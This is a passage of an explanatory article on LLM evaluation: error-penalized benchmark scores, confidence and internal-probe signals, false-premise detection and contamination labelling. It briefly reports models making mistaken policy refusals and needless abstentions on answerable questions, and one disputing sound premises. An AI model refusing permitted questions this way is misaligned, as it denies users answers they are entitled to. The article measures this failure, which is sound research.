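| Model | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Rank by reliability |
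|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 297 | 258 | 39 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 419 | 415 | 4 | 1 |
| *Always abstaining* | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71 | 77 | −6 | 8 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 383 | 466 | −83 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 240 | 383 | −143 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 359 | 695 | −336 | 5 |
| FLAN-T5-Base | 257 | 812 | −555 | 6 |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 174 | 902 | −728 | 7 |
| FLAN-T5-Large | 90 | 970 | −880 | 9 |

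Qwen3-8B moves from third place to first. Its 312 unnecessary abstentions earned nothing under the reliability score, but here they kept it from losing points for wrong guesses. Mistral falls below zero because more than half of its answers were wrong. Only two of the nine models score higher than a program that never answers.

Penalizing errors moves Qwen2.5-1.5B from eighth to third among the models, although it answered only 71 questions correctly. It rises because its many mistaken policy refusals score no worse than sensible abstentions, so refusals still need to be counted separately.

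The new order depends on the size of the penalty. Qwen3.5-9B stays ahead if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.78 points, which corresponds to a target of 44 percent. Above that, Qwen3-8B leads. A model's total is positive only when its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the target. Qwen3-8B has the highest accuracy on attempted questions, at 54 percent, so with any target above that, abstaining on every question would score higher than all nine models.

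Qwen3-8B's lead of 35 points is also uncertain. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error is about 24 points for Qwen3-8B's total and about 29 for Qwen3.5-9B's. Grading mistakes also matter more, because a right answer that the parser marks as wrong now lowers a model's score by two points instead of one. Qwen3.5-9B attempted more of the answerable questions and would gain more from a correction. It would regain first place if about one in eight of both models' answers marked wrong on answerable questions were right.

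Most importantly, Meng and colleagues never mentioned a penalty in their prompts. The standard prompt reserves abstention for answers that are "unknown or cannot be determined from the question" and sets no confidence threshold for answering. Qwen3.5-9B might have abstained more often if the prompt had stated that errors lose points. The recalculation therefore shows how useful the recorded answers would be to someone for whom an error is as bad as a right answer is good, but it can't show which of the nine models would score highest if the prompt included the penalty.

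### Frontier models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the factual-recall benchmark introduced earlier, also deducts one point per error. It reports scores per 100 questions, so they run from −100 to 100. When *AA-Omniscience* (2025) appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Frontier models have improved a lot since then. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with a score of 33 in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 by September. Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 comes from a revised version of the test, introduced in October. The results page for that version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48.

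The last set of scores doesn't continue the earlier series. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the revision halved the test to 3,000 questions, dropped those that had become too easy and removed the 600 that the firm had published with the first version. When the new version launched, 86 models' scores on its public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. If newer models do better on the public questions, that would be a sign of contamination.

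As before, a model's share of wrong answers is its accuracy minus its score. The missing figure for Carbon comes from the published error measure. The shares below are based on rounded figures and on the assumption that the revised version still deducts one point per error.

| Model and version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026, first version | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
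| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026, first version | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, revised version | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, revised version | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April but came third on the score, because it answered nearly every question and was often wrong. Among the newer models, Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones.

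Which of the two models is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were less than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a target of 35 percent. With a target of 75 percent, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With a target of 90 percent, Carbon would score about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130. As with Know2Guess, these scores come from applying new penalties to old answers, and either model might abstain more if the prompt announced a stricter target.

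Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", but defines it differently from Know2Guess. Know2Guess divides wrong answers by all attempted answers, while Artificial Analysis divides them by all questions the model didn't get right, including abstentions and partial answers. Carbon's rate is 11 percent by the Artificial Analysis definition and about 7 percent by the Know2Guess definition if partial answers are left out. For Fable 5.1 the figures are about 69 and 24 percent.

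A low rate on this measure doesn't require much knowledge. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent, but it is a very small model that presumably abstained on almost everything. On the revised version, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. Argon isn't among the top three by score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on the score, which combines knowledge with errors. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, but by the published rate that model is Argon.

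The firm's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now penalizes errors, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for. The index uses accuracy (10 percent of the total) and one minus the hallucination rate (5 percent) rather than the AA-Omniscience score itself.

Splitting the score in this way can penalize a model for answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong and abstains on 100, which is close to Fable 5.1's record. If it then answered ten of those 100 questions correctly, its accuracy would rise by one percentage point. But its hallucination rate would also rise, from 68.8 to 71.0 percent, because the 220 errors would be divided by the 310 questions it didn't get right instead of 320. Its contribution to the index would fall slightly, from 8.36 to 8.35 points. If the score were simply the percentage right minus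 the percentage wrong, the same ten answers would raise it from 46 to 47.

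## Can confidence or internal activity show that a model knows?

A confidence target is useful only if somebody can estimate how likely an answer is to be right. Researchers have tried several signals, each needing a different kind of access to the model.

| Signal | What the tester needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities behind the answer | How strongly the model favours these exact words |
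| Stated confidence | Only the output text | The percentage that the model outputs with its answer |
| Agreement | Several answers to the same question | How much the answers vary |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and a follow-up question | The probability of "True" when the tester asks whether a given answer is right |
| P(IK), for "I know" | Token probabilities and a preliminary question | The probability of "yes" when the tester asks whether the model can answer |
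| Internal classifier, or probe | The model's internal activations and labelled examples | Patterns that accompanied right answers, or answerable questions, in the examples |

Token probability is the most direct of these. On the Fermi question, the tester reads the probability the model gave to "Chicago". But a model may split its probability between "Chicago", "In Chicago" and "the University of Chicago", so each gets a low probability even though all three fit the same city. The probability can also be high because the model saw the test question in training.

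*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* introduced P(True) and P(IK) in 2022. P(IK) is estimated before the model answers, so it can also be used to decide whether to ask the model.

To build an internal classifier, researchers run a model on questions with known answers and record its activations, usually at the end of the question. They train a simple classifier to predict from these activations whether the model's answer will be right, and test it on new questions. Outside researchers can do this only with open-weight models, so the evidence below on frontier systems comes almost entirely from stated confidence.

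### Five samples that agree on a wrong answer

*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures agreement in meaning. The tester samples several answers, groups those that mean the same, and finds the share p of the answers in each group. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

which is zero when all the answers fall into one group and rises as they scatter. Here are three possible sets of five answers to the Fermi question:

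| Five answers | Entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago five times | 0 | Right |
| Chicago three times, New York twice | 0.97 | Right |
| New York five times | 0 | Wrong |

A tester who accepts any answer with an entropy below 0.5 would accept "New York" from the third model and reject "Chicago" from the second. Fermi did work in New York, so the third model's answers might agree because of a firm but false association rather than knowledge.

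Semantic entropy still works fairly well on average. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for separating Gemma-7B's right answers from its wrong ones on five sets of questions. They range from 0.72 to 0.84 for semantic entropy, from 0.68 to 0.84 for an entropy based on token probabilities, and from 0.57 to 0.79 for P(True).

Averages like these combine two kinds of error, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested separately. They drew 15 samples per question from four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and called an error self-consistent if every sample repeated it. They then measured how well each signal separated right answers from each kind of error:

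| Signal | AUROC, errors that varied | AUROC, errors that every sample repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Internal classifier, tested on a different dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The low figures for semantic entropy follow largely from the definition. If every sample repeats an error, the entropy is close to zero, and a right answer can't score much lower. The figures for the other signals are more informative because the definition doesn't force them to fall. Repeated errors were harder to detect even with the internal classifier.

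Larger models don't seem to solve this. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but as many repeated errors or slightly more. So when a larger model is wrong, it is more likely to be consistently wrong.

A second model can help detect errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding a classifier that used a second model's activations while that model processed the first model's answer.

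Reasoning also makes errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, so that each comparison used the same parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 38 to 51 percent. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so taking the majority answer did not become less useful overall. But in the 8B model, a high token probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on.

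Agreement among a model's sampled answers is the least reliable sign of knowledge on questions that people also tend to get wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy with five samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for internal classifiers.

Agreement among a model's answers can still work as well as special training for deciding which answers to withhold. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared semantic entropy, which measures this agreement, with TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. They made both abstain equally often. On average, 85 percent of the answers withheld using semantic entropy would have been wrong, compared with 84 percent for TruthRL and 59 percent for plain token probability. They also found that training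 a model for accuracy often weakened its confidence signals, so a cut-off chosen before such training may need to change afterwards.

### Percentages that models output

Measuring stated confidence doesn't require access to the model's internals, but in Know2Guess stated confidence was far from the share of right answers. The table covers the five instruction-tuned models with at least 3 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues didn't publish the models' average confidence, but it can't exceed the share of right answers plus the calibration error, and it equals that sum if confidence was too high in every bin.

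| Model | Right when answering | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54% | 0.42 | 96% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50% | 0.48 | 98% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 45% | 0.44 | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 0.54 | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34% | 0.57 | 91% |

All five models had an average confidence of around 90 percent or more, but in most cases between half and two thirds of their answers were wrong. They seem to have been overconfident throughout, although literal marking may explain part of the gap. No AUROC has been published to show whether their confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

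Recent commercial models do better on some tests. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures stated confidence with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always stating 50 percent would give 0.25. GPT-5 scored about 0.12 at its standard setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.10. Within a generation, the larger model always scored better, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.37, worse than stating 50 percent every time. On unknowable questions, strong models tended to give 25 percent, the lowest confidence available, even though far more than 25 percent of their guesses were right.

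Models with the same average confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a simple chart-reading quiz with 34 questions in three variants. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98 percent confidence, but GPT was right 97 percent of the time and Gemini 84 percent. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97 percent of the time, but averaged 89 percent confidence. Sánchez works alone at a company and the quiz is small, so these gaps may not hold elsewhere.

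Frontier models can be badly overconfident about hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to settle. They then removed problems that were flawed or already solved, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied it would settle about 54, but it settled nine. Its calibration error was 0.51, as large as those of the small models in Know2Guess, though the task was far harder.

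The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of this AUROC is roughly 0.10. The design also exaggerates overconfidence somewhat, because even if a model's forecasts were right on average across all conjectures, the conjectures it rated highest would include many it had overrated by chance. But this effect is very unlikely to explain a gap of 45 problems.

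One possible reason for these results is that stated confidence reflects something other than the chance of being right. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study in which stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later keep its answer or abstain than whether the answer was right. In another, the pattern of activations behind stated confidence was almost unrelated to the pattern that tracked accuracy. Calibration also depends on the prompt. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), explaining what each confidence level meant improved calibration in every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested.

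### Right, wrong and unanswerable

All these signals concern whether an answer is right. Wagner asked whether they can also show that a question has no answer. He tested his five models on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions from SelfAware. Each question fell into one of three groups: answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or unanswerable.

By "confidence", Wagner means two numbers that he calculated from the token probabilities, not a percentage that the model outputs. He trained the same simple type of classifier on these numbers and on the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt. He then repeated the test for false premises with CREPE, whose questions came from real users. The table shows the AUROC for each task:

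| Model | Right or wrong: confidence | Right or wrong: internal | Unanswerable: confidence | Unanswerable: internal | False premise: confidence | False premise: internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
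| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

In all five models, confidence separated right from wrong answers better than it detected unanswerable questions. In four of them, confidence was about as low on wrong answers as on unanswerable questions, with no statistically clear difference. A tester who sees low confidence therefore can't tell whether the model lacks the fact or the question has no answer.

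A classifier based on internal activations detected unanswerable questions almost perfectly, at 0.97 to 0.99, but it hardly distinguishes what a model knows from what it gets wrong. On a standardised scale, its average score for Gemma was 0.90 for questions answered correctly, 0.86 for those answered wrongly and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. A high score means that the question resembles answerable questions, but the model may still not know the answer.

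Wagner checked whether his labels had caused this, since they had taught the classifier to group correctly and incorrectly answered questions together. He trained another version without any incorrectly answered questions, and it still ranked such questions above unanswerable ones, with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98.

Much of the near-perfect result seems to come from SelfAware's wording, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.87. On CREPE, where wording reveals much less, the AUROC from internal activity fell to about 0.7. A simpler method, which compares the average activations for false-premise and sound questions, did slightly better, at 0.74 to 0.78. Confidence was close to chance at separating the two, so the models answered both kinds of question about equally fluently.

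Some of the internal signal carries over between types of question. Classifiers trained on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE without further training. For Gemma, the SelfAware classifier also scored 0.76 on questions about invented and real countries. Confidence scored higher on those questions, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about the invented names. So confidence can detect some unanswerable questions, but it fails when a model answers them confidently.

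*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports similar limits in six open-weight models. Internal classifiers carried over well between datasets with the same kind of problem, such as missing information in mathematics (AUROC 0.77 to 0.97). Classifiers trained on questions that nobody can answer carried over poorly to mathematics, although this difference shrank when the researchers controlled for wording. In conversations, classifiers trained on single questions could not detect when the user had supplied enough information. Classifiers trained on conversations could, but did no better than a program that only counted words.

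### Asking a model to check the premise

Asking the model directly also helped little on CREPE. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.66. When Wagner asked the models whether a question had a false premise, four reached 0.64 to 0.67, and Qwen2.5-3B scored below chance because it accepted almost every premise.

He then tried an instruction to point out any false assumption instead of answering. He used 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, and compared giving the instruction every time with giving it only for the 35 percent of questions that an internal classifier found most suspicious:

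| When the model received the instruction | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises disputed | Llama-3.1-8B: sound premises disputed | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises disputed | Qwen2.5-7B: sound premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| On a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| On the 35% with the most suspicious activations | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

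In one mistaken objection, Llama denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. The instruction made the models more likely to object, but not much better at identifying what warranted an objection.

The internal classifier made the objections more selective. Wagner writes that it roughly tripled their precision, but his figures support a smaller gain for Llama. When half the premises were false, the share of justified objections rose from 56 to 75 percent. If a quarter of the questions had false premises, as in CREPE as a whole, the share would rise from 30 to 50 percent. A justified objection can still contain a wrong correction. When the models always received the instruction, an automatic check accepted Llama's correction on 47 percent of the false premises and Qwen's on 61 percent.

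### A rule with two thresholds

Since confidence and internal activity detect different failures, Wagner combined them in a rule that lets the model answer only if the question's answerability score and the confidence in the answer are both high enough. He limited each type of error separately, allowing the model to answer at most 15 percent of the unanswerable questions and at most 50 percent of the answerable questions it would get wrong.

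The procedure has three steps, each with its own set of questions:

1. Choose the two thresholds that keep the most right answers within both limits.
2. Fix the thresholds, count the errors on new questions and calculate how high each true error rate could plausibly be. The rule passes only if both upper bounds are within the limits, with 90 percent confidence for the two together.
3. Measure on a third set how many right answers the rule keeps.

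For Llama-3.1-8B, in the second step, the rule let through none of the 41 unanswerable questions, which gives an upper bound of 7 percent. It let through 3 of the 18 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 38 percent. Both bounds are within the limits. In the third step, the rule kept 75 percent of the right answers, while a single threshold on confidence kept 31 percent.

Those percentages are based on 16 right answers, of which the two rules kept 12 and 5. A 95 percent confidence interval for 12 out of 16 is about 50 to 90 percent. The other models had between 8 and 17 right answers in this step. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions, the rule passed 68 times for Llama but 18 times for Gemma.

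The two-threshold rule is also not clearly the best one. For Llama, a classifier that merged both signals into one score met the same limits and kept 13 of the 16 right answers. Wagner says in his abstract that only the two-threshold rule met the limits for Qwen2.5-14B, but in his table a threshold on answerability alone met them too. The main benefit of two thresholds is that a tester can report a separate limit for each type of error. The limit on wrong answers is loose, though, and Wagner could not meet a stricter one for any model.

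### What an internal classifier detects

A classifier that reads a model's internal activity can predict whether an answer will be correct before the model produces it. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on trivia questions for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifiers also worked on other knowledge tests and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Their scores corresponded closely to when the models replied "I don't know".

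The classifier might be detecting the model's knowledge, or only that the question is easy. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. If a model's activations contain information about its knowledge that another model's lack, they should predict its success better. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. This could be because the models were right or wrong together on about 80 percent of factual questions, so one model's success was a good guide to another's.

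Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent for factual questions and none for mathematics. The same trends appeared when they added a 32-billion-parameter model. Activations seem to contain some information about whether a particular model knows a fact, but a classifier mostly picks up how hard the question is for models in general.

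*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of correctness across questions once question difficulty was taken into account. They could still help distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the difference.

Some researchers claim that a model's activations reveal knowledge that doesn't show in its answers. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), classifiers trained on activations chose the right option more often than the models did. But these classifiers were also given the right answers to other questions in the same dataset during training, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

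*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) disputes the claim more directly. It had models judge whether statements were valid and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Without any training, the difference between these probabilities separated valid statements from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98. A classifier using the model's internal activity raised the AUROC by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models often judged wrongly because they favoured one of the two words, which a tester can correct by moving the cut-off. In this case the output probabilities already contained the "hidden" knowledge, and it was lost only in the final choice of word.

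### Forcing a model to answer

Another way to look for withheld knowledge is to remove the option to abstain. The answer-only prompt that Meng and colleagues used did this and told the model to guess if uncertain:

| Model | Abstentions on answerable questions, standard prompt | Right answers, standard prompt | Right answers, forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 285 | 240 | 279 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | 359 | 305 |

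The 39 right answers that Qwen2.5-3B gained are weak evidence that it had known some of the answers it withheld. Even if all 39 came from the 285 questions on which it had abstained, it got only 14 percent of those right. Random guessing would do better than that on the multiple-choice questions, though not on the open ones.

Llama-3-8B had almost nothing to withhold and still lost 54 right answers, more than Qwen gained, so the results reflect other effects of the prompt as well as withheld knowledge. Qwen2.5-3B gave more right answers (314) with the compact prompt, which allowed it to abstain, than when it was forced to answer.

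A cleaner test would remove only the abstention tag from the prompt and ask each question several times. Meng and colleagues released every model's outputs, so anyone can also check how many of the 285 questions Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly when it had to answer, and whether that was better than guessing.

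## How do test questions get contamination-risk labels?

A language model can learn from a textbook or from a test's answer file that Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago. The model answers "Chicago" in both cases, but learning it from the answer file counts as contamination rather than knowledge.

Where a model learned an answer matters because testers use a sample of questions to estimate how much it knows about the many facts they didn't ask about. A model that learned about Fermi's reactor from a textbook has probably learned other facts from the same book, so its score is a reasonable guide to what else it knows. If it learned the answer from the answer file, it may know nothing outside that file.

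Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*. On tests of factual knowledge, they count a word-for-word copy of the question as contamination, but they would probably not count other text that conveys the same information, because a model needs some such text to learn the fact.

A contamination-risk label can therefore describe three different things:

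- *The text*: whether the question's wording appears in a corpus (a collection of training text) or somewhere public.
- *The fact*: how widely other texts state the answer.
- *A model's training*: whether a particular model's training data included the question, which is exposure.

How common a fact is, how widely a test question has been copied, and whether a model saw the question in training don't always go together. Many texts place Fermi's reactor in Chicago, but a model that has learned this may never have seen the test question. A widely copied test can also include a question about an obscure fact. And a model may not have seen a question that is on thousands of web pages, if the developer removed it from the training data.

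### Five sources of labels

| Source of the label | What the labeller needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training corpus | Whether similar wording was in the data | Misses paraphrases and translations, and picks up common phrases |
| Publication date | The question's date and the model's training cutoff | That the question is too new for the model to have seen it | Outsiders can't check the cutoff |
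| Release status | The test's history: public, delayed or hidden | How easily a developer could have collected the question | Hidden questions can leak |
| Marker string | The corpus, or the model's output | That the data included a file with the marker | Copies may leave the marker out |
| Rules of thumb | Only the question and its answer | A rough guess at the risk | Confuse a well-known fact with a well-known question |

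A publication date can rule out exposure if the question appeared after the model's training ended. But *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that developers report the cutoff dates themselves and nobody else can verify them. Search tools and later stages of training can also expose the model to newer text.

It may also be unclear which date applies. For zone C of Know2Guess, Meng and colleagues altered questions from older public datasets and released the altered versions in 2026. A model with a 2024 cutoff can't have seen the new wording, but it may well have seen the original question.

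Release status is easier to establish. Meng and colleagues suggest pairing a public question set with a hidden test that draws on recent sources. The hidden questions would become public after a delay, and testers would report the public, delayed and hidden results separately. Hidden questions aren't completely safe, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the questions to its developer's servers. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million test samples from 263 datasets this way.

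A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that test authors insert into their files. Developers can search their corpus for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included such a file, though not necessarily every question in the test. A corpus without the marker can still contain the Fermi question, because someone who pastes the question into a forum usually won't copy the marker with it.

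### The tags in Know2Guess

Meng and colleagues used rules of thumb to tag the answerable questions in Know2Guess for contamination risk. They considered how the source question is phrased, how well known the subject is (its "public salience") and how stereotyped the accepted answer is. Their paper gives no formula for combining the three cues. Of the 867 answerable test questions, 531 (61 percent) have the highest risk tag.

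The cues are plausible, but whether the tags predict anything about the models' answers is a separate issue. A question about a famous reactor is more likely to be in several quizzes than one about a minor official, and familiar phrasing may mean that people have copied the question. But fame also makes a fact easier to learn from ordinary text, so a model that does better on high-risk questions may have seen them before or may have read more about their subjects.

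All 867 questions come from public datasets, so release status would have given them all the same label. The tags do distinguish between the questions, but on much weaker evidence.

### Overlap rules from GPT-3 to Llama 2

Developers have the training corpus, so they can search it for the test questions. They usually look for an *n-gram*, which is a run of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Singh and colleagues collected the rules behind several well-known models:

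| Model | What counts as a match | When a question counts as contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | A run of 8 to 13 words, depending on the test | Any match |
| PaLM (Google) | A run of 8 tokens | More than 70% of the question's 8-token runs match |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | One of three random 50-character strings from the question | Any match |
| Llama 2 (Meta) | A run of at least 10 tokens, with up to 4 mismatches | Matches cover more than a set share of the tokens, such as 20% or 80% |

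For PaLM, they give the length as 8 in their description and 13 in a summary table, so that figure is uncertain.

The choice of rule has a large effect on the labels. GPT-3's rule flagged more than 90 percent of the questions in DROP, a reading test. Even so, developers often reported that contamination had little effect on scores, or that models did worse on the full test than on the questions without a match. Singh and colleagues suspect that the rules flagged many harmless questions and missed many harmful ones.

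A rule can flag a harmless match. Know2Guess includes the question "Where was the first nuclear reactor built, by Enrico Fermi?" Suppose an encyclopedia article contains the words "the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi". Without punctuation, eight of the question's ten words match in a row. A rule that accepts any eight-word match would label the question contaminated, even though a model should learn the fact from articles like this one.

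### Four scores for one question

Singh and colleagues compared four ways of turning matches into a contamination score between 0 and 1. The first three in the table below follow earlier work, and the fourth is their own. The worked example is a 20-token question with a minimum match of 8 tokens. In one case, the corpus contains two separate 8-token pieces of the question, and in the other, a single 16-token piece.

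| Score | What it measures | Two 8-token matches | One 16-token match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token match | Share of tokens inside any match | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| N-gram match | Share of the question's 8-token runs that match | 2/13 = 0.15 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Token extend | Share of tokens inside any match, after extending each match as far as possible | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Longest match | Share of tokens inside the longest match | 8/20 = 0.40 | 16/20 = 0.80 |

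The n-gram score divides by 13 because a run of 8 tokens can start at any of the first 13 positions. Token extend and longest match can allow a few mismatched tokens, but the example allows none.

With a threshold of 0.5, the question with two short matches counts as contaminated under token match and token extend but clean under n-gram match and longest match. All four scores give the same label to the question with one long match.

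Longest match gives less weight to short pieces because they may come from unrelated documents. A mathematics problem might contain the phrase "to make every square inch of the", for example, which could easily appear in a text about something else. Several such phrases can cover most of a question even if nobody has published the question itself.

### ConTAM: choosing a threshold by its effect

No list of truly contaminated questions exists against which to check these scores. Singh and colleagues therefore judge a score by whether models do better on the questions it flags. Their Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) has four steps:

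1. Give every question in a test a contamination score.
2. Choose a threshold and divide the questions into a contaminated group and a clean group.
3. Subtract the model's accuracy on the clean group from its accuracy on the whole test. The difference is the *estimated performance gain*.
4. Repeat this with other thresholds and keep the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a gain.

Suppose a model gets 60 percent of 1,000 questions right. A threshold flags 400 of them, and the model gets 55 percent of the other 600 right. The estimated performance gain is the difference between the two scores, 5 percentage points. If the threshold had flagged only two questions, the gain would have been close to zero even if the model had answered both correctly, because two questions hardly affect the overall score.

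In step 4, ConTAM divides the gain by a standard error to get a z-score. The standard error is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the results on the whole test and N is the number of clean questions. Here σ is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so the standard error is 0.49/√600 = 0.02 and the z-score is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. If two thresholds give the same gain, the one that flags fewer questions has the higher z-score, so ConTAM selects the more cautious of the two labels.

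Singh and colleagues choose a threshold for each combination of model and test, so the same question can have different labels for different models. One question in GSM8K, a mathematics test, is about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. The closest match in the training data of Meta's Llama 1 models was a phrase with the same number of motorcycles but a different number of cars, and the question's score was 0.115. That is below the best threshold for the two smaller Llama models (0.12) and above the best thresholds for the two larger ones (0.10 and 0.11), so the question counts as clean for the smaller models, which got it wrong, and contaminated for the larger ones, which got it right. This fits the idea that only the larger models could use the match, but larger models are also better at arithmetic.

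The best threshold varied more between tests than between models, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 between tests and 0.02 between models on the same test. Most of the best thresholds were well below the 0.5 used in the worked example. At a threshold of 0.1, all four scores would label the 20-token question contaminated, even with only two short matches.

### What ConTAM found

Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 tests and seven models: four Llama 1 models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion. They had access to the training corpora of both families.

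Longest match worked best overall. It detected a statistically significant gain in 54 combinations of model and test, compared with 33 to 37 for each of the other scores. It was the only score that detected any significant gain on GSM8K, MATH (another mathematics test) and MBPP (a programming test). But it generally did worse than the others on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible ending for a text.

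Short and rare matches were important. When the minimum length was 8 tokens, 68 percent of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, had some match in the Llama corpus, compared with 34 percent when the minimum was 10. The additional questions increased the estimated gain for the largest Llama model, so the 10-token minimum had probably missed some useful matches. Ignoring text that occurred only once in the corpus probably missed some too. Allowing a few mismatched tokens hardly changed how the questions ranked by contamination.

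The estimated gains were often larger than developers had reported for their own models. The largest Llama model gained an estimated 18 points on the programming test HumanEval, 25 on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard and at least 10 on three other tests. The Pythia models' estimated gains were mostly between 2 and 8 points. On about half of the tests, larger models gained more than smaller ones. On some others, including TriviaQA and HellaSwag, the larger Llama models gained less, perhaps because they already did well on the clean questions.

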